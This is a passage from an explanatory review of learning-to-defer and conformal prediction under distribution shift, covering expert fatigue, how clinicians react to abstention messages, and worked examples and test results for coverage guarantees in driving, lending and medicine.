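| Fatigue cuts the expert's accuracy to 65% on all cases | 102 | 92 |
| The system mistakes half of the unusual cases for ordinary ones | 72 | 52 |
| The model and the expert both lose 10 points on all cases | 152 | 152 |

In the last row, the number of errors nearly triples, yet the old rule is still the best one. A rule goes out of date when there is a change in which cases the model handles better than the expert, and neither one's accuracy alone is enough to detect that change.

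Both accuracies can remain unchanged when the system misclassifies unusual cases as ordinary. The "defer" output is also a network score, so on unfamiliar inputs the network can be confidently wrong about whether to defer.

The cost of consulting an expert can change as well, as it did when the San Francisco blackout overloaded Waymo's remote staff.

Some of these changes are hard for the system to detect because it normally receives the expert's answers only on the cases it defers. If it stops deferring because the expert is tired, it will get no answers that could show when the expert has recovered.

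### Experts who get tired

A study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms found that the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite this as a reason to let the deferral rule change over time. Their system compares the model's confidence with the expert's likely accuracy at that moment. One version has a separate "defer" output for each position in a work session. Another uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next, including whether the expert's last observed answer was right.

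They compared both versions with ordinary learning to defer, which ignores time. The table gives the recurrent version's accuracy, or its AUC for X-rays.

| Task | Source of the expert's drift | Ignoring time | Following time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | Accuracy curves of three real crowd workers | 90.4%, 91.5%, 93.9% | 93.7%, 93.7%, 94.8% |
| Chest X-rays | Fatigue pattern of trainee radiologists, exaggerated, for two groups | 0.792, 0.774 | 0.836, 0.806 |
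| Abusive tweets | Three invented curves | 90.7%, 91.1%, 93.0% | 92.1%, 92.5%, 93.9% |

The tests used simulated experts whose chance of being right depended only on the time, not on the difficulty of the case. For the X-rays, the researchers took the daily pattern from a study of 117,402 trainee reports, which measured how closely each report matched the version that senior staff approved. More realistic drift was too small to change the deferral decisions, so they amplified the pattern until the simulated radiologist's accuracy ranged from about 50% to 100%, which they call a stress test. The need to amplify the pattern suggests that ordinary fatigue may not matter much to a deferral system of this kind.

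The photograph test comes closest to real behaviour. It used CIFAR-10H, in which 2,571 crowd workers each labelled 200 photographs. Only 18 became more than 10 percentage points less accurate in the second half of their session, and the researchers chose their three experts from those 18. When they replayed the three workers' actual answers, the recurrent version gained 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points over the rule that ignored time, though the smallest gain could be due to chance. But the simulated workers used in training followed curves taken from those same 200 answers, so the training data in effect already included each worker's decline.

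Most of the gain came from knowing the schedule. The recurrent version lost at most 0.36 points without feedback on the expert's answers. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the schedule, but it didn't fully offset the unexpected change. During an unexpected 15-point drop in accuracy, the gains over the rule that ignored time shrank from 3.3 points to 2.4, from 2.2 to 0.7, and from 0.9 to 0.2. When the session ran longer than any in training and one worker's accuracy fell further, the recurrent version did 1.6 points worse than the rule that ignored time.

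Mou and colleagues also mention two risks that the accuracy figures don't capture. An employer could use the records of an expert's correctness to monitor staff. And as the expert tires, the model takes over more cases, which reduces human oversight when no one is alert enough to notice the model's errors.

### Experts whose skills and availability change

Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) dropped the fixed schedule in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*. Their system keeps learning while in use, even as the available experts change. For each case, it chooses a category or one of the available experts, then learns only whether that choice was right. It sometimes has to choose at random to learn about the alternatives. In the experiments, it chose at random for half of the early cases, 10% by the 10,000th case and about 3% by the 100,000th.

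The main test was sorting news stories, where random choices are harmless. They would be hard to accept in a clinic or a car, because the system can pick a category at random as well as an expert. Randomizing only the choice of expert would be safer, but the system would then learn less about its own answers.

The news test used 100,000 Reuters stories in four categories. Each of three simulated experts was perfect on two categories and guessed on the others. During the test, their specialities gradually moved to other categories, and their availability changed at random, starting at 70%. The system kept getting more accurate during this drift, which was entirely artificial, and it mostly consulted experts on stories they could classify.

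The only comparison with a fixed confidence rule used experts who didn't change. Dang and colleagues sorted real people's labels for photographs into three groups, treated each group as an expert, and added errors until each expert was right about 44% of the time. The learned deferral rule reached 65.2% accuracy, compared with 61.5% for a rule that kept the model's answers when its confidence was at least 50% and sent the rest to a random expert.

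The learned rule did better because it picked the right expert, even though it consulted one on about 95% of the photographs, compared with 55% for the confidence rule. The experts it picked were right 58 to 80% of the time, compared with 35 to 43% under random assignment. This advantage would disappear if only one expert were available.

### What experts are told about a deferred case

Most deferral research, including the CoDoC tests, uses answers that experts gave without knowing that a model had declined the case. Those answers show how experts would handle deferred cases only if knowing about the deferral doesn't change their decisions. Bondi and colleagues tested this assumption in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) with real wildlife conservation data. They varied whether people learned that the model had deferred and whether they saw its prediction. People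 were significantly more accurate when they knew that the model had deferred but didn't see its prediction.

One plausible reason is that people take more care when they see the message, while a prediction would sway them towards an answer that is probably unreliable. If so, people who see only the message may answer more accurately than they would unaided, and a deferral system could do better than its developers calculated from unaided answers.

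A more recent experiment, with a different task and different participants, found that the same message can be dangerous. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey, Banovic and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians working without AI, with AI predictions, and with a system that hid predictions likely to be harmful. Hiding those predictions partly restored the accuracy that clinicians lost when they saw inaccurate ones. But when clinicians were told that the AI had abstained, they left significantly more patients who needed treatment untreated. The effect was strongest among clinicians who hadn't used AI in their practice before. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the AI had found nothing wrong, although the experiment doesn't establish the reason.

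The types of error can matter more than the total. Suppose clinicians receive 100 deferred cases. Without any message, they miss 2 patients who need treatment and treat 10 who don't. When told that the AI abstained, they miss 4 and needlessly treat 6. Total errors fall from 12 to 10, so a system loss that counts all errors equally would improve. But if a missed patient is 20 times as harmful as a needless treatment, the harm rises from 50 to 86. To detect this, a hospital would have to record the two kinds of error separately, among clinicians who receive the same message that the system will show in use.

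## Methods with mathematical guarantees and the assumptions they need

Developers usually have no proof that a confidence threshold or deferral rule will keep the error rate similar on new cases, but some methods come with one. The best known is conformal prediction, which outputs several labels when a single label would be too risky. Each proof relies on an assumption about how new cases relate to old ones.

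### Conformal prediction step by step

Vladimir Vovk and his colleagues pioneered conformal prediction in the 1990s. It turns a classifier's scores into a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 80%. The developer needs some labelled cases held out from the classifier's training.

Suppose a car's classifier chooses between "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "other", and the developer has nine held-out cases. The developer first gives each case a nonconformity score, here 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct label. A confident correct answer scores near 0 and a confident error near 1. The nine scores, from lowest to highest, are 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.40, 0.65 and 0.90.

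The developer then sets the threshold at a quantile of these scores. With n held-out cases and a target of 80%, the threshold is the score at position 0.8 × (n + 1), rounded up, which here is the eighth score, 0.65. For each new object, the system outputs every label that would score 0.65 or less, meaning every label with a probability of at least 35%.

| Pedestrian | Cyclist | Other | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
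| 84% | 11% | 5% | Pedestrian |
| 48% | 42% | 10% | Pedestrian or cyclist |
| 34% | 33% | 33% | No label |

The system can act when the output is a single label, and abstain or defer when it contains several labels or none.

This works because, if the new object comes from the same source as the other nine, its score is equally likely to hold any of the ten ranks. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest, in which case the output contains the correct label. This holds whatever the quality of the classifier, but a poor classifier will produce larger sets. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives the general result. With n existing scores and a permitted miss rate of α, the chance that the set contains the correct label is at least 1 − α and, if no scores tie, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

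Researchers call this chance "coverage". In conformal prediction, coverage is the share of outputs that contain the correct label, so a system that always output all three labels would have 100% coverage without ever settling on an answer. The word has a different meaning in selective prediction, where it is the share of cases a model answers.

The guarantee requires the held-out and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The training data need not be exchangeable with them, because the classifier is already fixed when the developer computes the scores. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025), the guarantee failed on tumour images from a new source, but held again after the researchers reset the threshold with 1,000 labelled images from that source. The guarantee can also fail if the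 categories become more or less common.

### What the average hides

The guarantee is an average over all cases, so it can hold overall while failing for a subgroup. If 10% of loan applicants would default, a system that outputs "will repay" for everyone has 90% coverage and misses every default. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a model that has memorised 90% of the population can reach 90% coverage by being right about those people and wrong about everyone else.

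One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each category. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) found that ordinary conformal prediction missed its coverage target for the rarer category, while separate thresholds restored coverage to at least 90%. But the system then abstained on 26% to 46% of cases, depending on the model. No method can guarantee coverage for every possible input without making strong assumptions or producing prediction sets too large to be useful.

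Average coverage can also be high when the error rate is high among the cases a system acts on. Suppose a lender's system has 90% coverage on 1,000 applicants, so its output omits the true outcome for 100 of them. For 600 applicants it outputs both "will repay" and "will default", which can't be wrong. All 100 errors are therefore among the 400 applicants with a single label, an error rate of 25%.

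*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) addresses this by controlling the risk from the predictions a system accepts, though it too assumes exchangeable data. With only two labels, conformal prediction may offer little advantage over an ordinary confidence threshold. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026) tested software that checks face photographs against an official standard and can prompt a retake. Ordinary thresholds tuned on the same data had false positive rates no higher than those of the conformal methods, at similar retake rates. However, the conformal version with separate thresholds controls coverage within each category, which an ordinary threshold does not guarantee.

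Zhou and colleagues instead train a second model to predict where the first will be wrong, and use its predictions to build the prediction sets. They tested this on tumour images, 10% of which came from a hospital absent from the first model's training data. Every method reached 90% coverage overall, but ordinary conformal prediction fell well short of that on the images where the first model was unreliable. The second model raised coverage on those images without making the sets much larger. It needed several hundred or more labelled images from the new mix of hospitals.

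The guarantee also holds only on average across the sets of held-out cases the developer might have drawn. With 100 held-out cases and a 90% target, a particular system's coverage could easily be anywhere from about 84% to 95%. With 1,000 held-out cases, the range narrows to about 88% to 92%.

### Reweighting the held-out cases

Tibshirani and colleagues extended conformal prediction to covariate shift, in which only the distribution of inputs changes. Their method weights each held-out case by how much more or less common inputs like it have become, measured as the input's density in the new data divided by its density in the old data.

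In the earlier example, suppose that three of the nine held-out scores (0.10, 0.40 and 0.90) come from night-time images, and that the car will now drive at night two thirds of the time instead of one third. Night images will be twice as common, so each gets a weight of 2, and daytime images will be half as common, so each gets 0.5. A new night image also gets a weight of 2, which brings the total weight to 11. The eight smallest scores now have only 7/11, or 64%, of the total weight, so the threshold rises from 0.65 to 0.90. The system then outputs every label with a probability of at least 10%, and its output for the first object in the table becomes "pedestrian or cyclist".

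Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, with a coverage target of 90%. Ordinary conformal prediction achieved 90.2% coverage without a shift and 82.2% after they changed the mix of test cases. Weighting by the true ratios raised coverage to 90.8%, but results varied more from trial to trial because uneven weights make the held-out set less informative. By a standard formula, the nine weighted cases in the driving example provide about as much information as six equally weighted ones.

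In practice, developers have to estimate the ratios from many unlabelled new cases. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) stresses that the estimates must be accurate for the guarantee to hold, which is difficult when the inputs have many dimensions, as images do. Weighting can't make up for held-out data that contain no snow, and it can't correct for a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, such as the one that came with higher car payments.

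### Adjusting the threshold after each outcome

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, avoid having to describe the shift at all. Their system makes its sets larger after each miss and slightly smaller after each success. It does this by changing the miss rate that it uses to set the threshold:

new rate = old rate + γ × (target miss rate − error)

The error is 1 if the last set missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the step size. With a target of 10% and γ at 0.005, the value they used, a miss lowers the rate by 0.45 percentage points and a success raises it by 0.05. Nine successes therefore cancel one miss, and the rate stays level only if one set in ten misses.

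If the rate falls below zero, the system outputs every possible answer, so it can't miss and the rate goes back up. If the rate rises above 1, the system outputs nothing, so it always misses and the rate comes back down. Because the rate can't drift far, the average miss rate has to approach 10%. With these settings, the average miss rate over T cases differs from 10% by at most 181/T, whatever the data. That limit is about 18 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 1.8 after 10,000.

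Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock-market volatility, where each outcome is known within a day. It performed well on all 12 stocks, while a fixed threshold failed badly on some of them, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

A system can meet a long-run average and still do badly for a period. For example, it could miss repeatedly during a storm and make up for it with very large sets afterwards. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), a later paper by the same researchers, provides bounds for shorter periods and drops several unrealistic assumptions behind their earlier short-period result.

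*Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty for Credit Scores*, an online textbook chapter, recommends the adaptive method as the default for credit models in use. It points out that loan data arrive in time order and so aren't exchangeable, which means ordinary conformal prediction overstates its coverage when it claims "95% coverage". But the adaptive method needs to know each outcome before it can adjust. If a lender decides 1,000 applications a month and default takes up to two years to establish, it will have made 24,000 decisions before the first month's outcomes are complete. The lender never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid, so it can control the miss rate only among the people it approves.

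Counting unfinished loans as repaid would make matters worse, because the system would record too few misses and shrink its sets. More applicants would then get a single confident label just as defaults were building up. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026), which uses LendingClub data, lists incomplete outcomes and the age of loans as possible sources of bias when comparing loans from different years. Self-driving cars have a similar problem because nobody checks most of their labels.

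### Abstaining on what the training data leave open

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved in *Beyond Perturbations* that a selective classifier can limit both its errors and its needless abstentions on new data of any kind, even data chosen by an adversary. The classifier needs unlabelled examples from the new setting as well as labelled training examples.

However good its learning method is, a system must sometimes abstain if it is to avoid guessing. Suppose a system labels an object "pedestrian" if its height falls within a range learned from training data. The training pedestrians are all between 1.5 and 1.9 metres tall, and the other training objects are all below 0.8 or above 2.5 metres. A range starting at 1.0 metres and one starting at 1.4 metres can both fit this data perfectly, but they disagree about a new object that is 1.2 metres tall, so the system has to guess or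 abstain.

Abstaining on every input that the training data leave open would be too cautious, and could mean rejecting everything even when nothing has changed. Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, uses the unlabelled examples to find out which gaps matter:

1. It trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled examples.
2. It searches for another rule that agrees with the classifier on every training example but disagrees with it on a large share of the new ones.
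3. It rejects all inputs on which the two disagree, then searches again.
4. It stops when no remaining rule disagrees on more than a small share, ε, of the new examples.

The correct rule fits all the training examples, so it is always one of the candidates. When the search stops, the correct rule can disagree with the classifier on at most ε of the new examples, and those disagreements are the classifier's errors. Rejectron also never rejects a training example, so with enough training data it will rarely reject new examples of the same kind.

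The unlabelled examples also help catch repeated errors. If the classifier mislabels one unusual type of trailer, a new setting could contain thousands of them. Each might look normal on its own, but Rejectron can detect that an alternative rule would label the whole cluster differently. In one experiment, the researchers trained a classifier on handwritten lower-case letters and tested it on a mixture of lower-case letters and capitals. A variant of Rejectron rejected mostly capitals and was highly accurate on the letters it accepted.

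The proof assumes that the correct rule is the same in both settings and belongs to a known class of limited flexibility. Researchers measure flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the rules in a class can label in every possible combination. It is 2 for rules based on a range of heights. With a VC dimension of 10, a million labelled examples and a million unlabelled ones, the theorem limits errors to about 7% of new cases and needless abstentions to about 3.4%. With 10,000 of each, the limits are 57% and 29%. Modern neural networks are so flexible that the limits would be too loose to be useful at realistic amounts of data.

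The 7% is a share of all new cases, including those the system rejects. After a large shift, the system might reject 90% of cases, and more than two thirds of its answers could then be wrong without violating the theorem. The theorem also can't limit how often the system abstains, because that depends on how much the old and new data overlap.

Lending breaks the assumptions more clearly than driving does, because applicants with identical files can have different outcomes. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best rule in the class has an error rate of η, no method can guarantee that errors and needless abstentions together stay below a level proportional to √η. For an unavoidable error rate of 4%, that level is on the order of 20%.

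*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) keeps the assumptions about the correct rule but gets stronger results by assigning a fixed loss to each abstention, as Chow's rule does. Its algorithm chooses where to abstain by minimising the worst-case loss over all rules consistent with the training data. The expected loss is at most the loss per abstention multiplied by the distance between the old and new data, plus a term that shrinks quickly with more data. Suppose an error counts as a loss of 1 and an abstention as 0.1, and 10% of new cases are of a kind missing from the training data. With a VC dimension of 10 and 10,000 examples of each type, the average loss is at most about 0.04.

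### Promised and achieved coverage in recent tests

Taylor and colleagues used a variant called conformal risk control to set object-detection thresholds for different weather. It limits an average loss, here the share of objects the detector misses in each image. If the limit is 20% and there are 99 held-out images, the developer picks the highest threshold at which the detector misses an average of no more than 19.2% of objects per held-out image, which leaves a small margin for a new image.

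In *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) widened the boxes a detector draws around objects so that each box would contain the whole object. They allowed a 10% miss rate for each of a box's four coordinates, so the guarantee for the whole box was only 60%. The method in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) output a circle meant to contain a road user's future position.

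The closest evidence for lending comes from other business records. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, tested eight supply-chain classification tasks during the Covid pandemic. For a medical comparison, *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) examines five models that predict chronic kidney disease.

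| Test | How the new data differed from the held-out data | Promised | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects detected, threshold from clear days | Night | 80% | 64–72% |
| Objects detected, one threshold for all bad weather | Fog only | 80% | 75% |
| Objects detected, a threshold for each kind of weather | No difference | 80% | 81% |
| Boxes containing the object, detector used on unfamiliar roads | No difference | 60% | 69–72% |
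| Future positions, corrected for the shift | Turning instead of driving straight | 90% | 90.5% |
| Supply-chain tasks | After July 2020 instead of February to July | 90% | 12–100% |
| Kidney disease | A different group of patients | 90% | 21–25% |

Coverage stayed at the target level when the held-out data matched the new data or the method corrected for the difference. Ries and colleagues used a detector trained on other roads but set its thresholds with labelled images from the new roads. Their result therefore shows that conformal prediction can work with an unsuitable detector, but they did not test it under an unexpected change. The guarantee also applies only to objects the detector finds.

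Matching thresholds to the weather requires the car to identify the weather. Taylor and colleagues tried to estimate it from camera images, but their estimators couldn't distinguish fog from other conditions.

Meeting a coverage target doesn't make the output useful. Ries and colleagues also built label sets for one collection of road images, on which their detector was right more than 99% of the time. With a 99% target, the sets contained the correct label 99.85% of the time but averaged 1.77 labels, so many sets were ambiguous. The researchers didn't try this on the unfamiliar roads, where they expected larger sets. In the future-position test, moving from Boston to Singapore made almost no difference. But the simple prediction method needed a circle with a radius of about 24 metres to reach 90% coverage, and a car that avoided every such circle could hardly drive in traffic.

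Over the same period, coverage in Lee's eight tasks fell by between 0.1 and 77 percentage points. In the tasks that failed badly, the models became more confident as they made more errors. Standard tests for distribution shift detected a change in all eight tasks but didn't indicate which would fail. A model's reliance on its single most important input was a better predictor, although one task with heavy reliance was barely affected. A lender could check for this reliance before using a model that depends mostly on one credit score, but the check worked well only for gradient-boosted models, which add up many small decision trees. Adaptive updating restored the average coverage but made the prediction sets much less informative.
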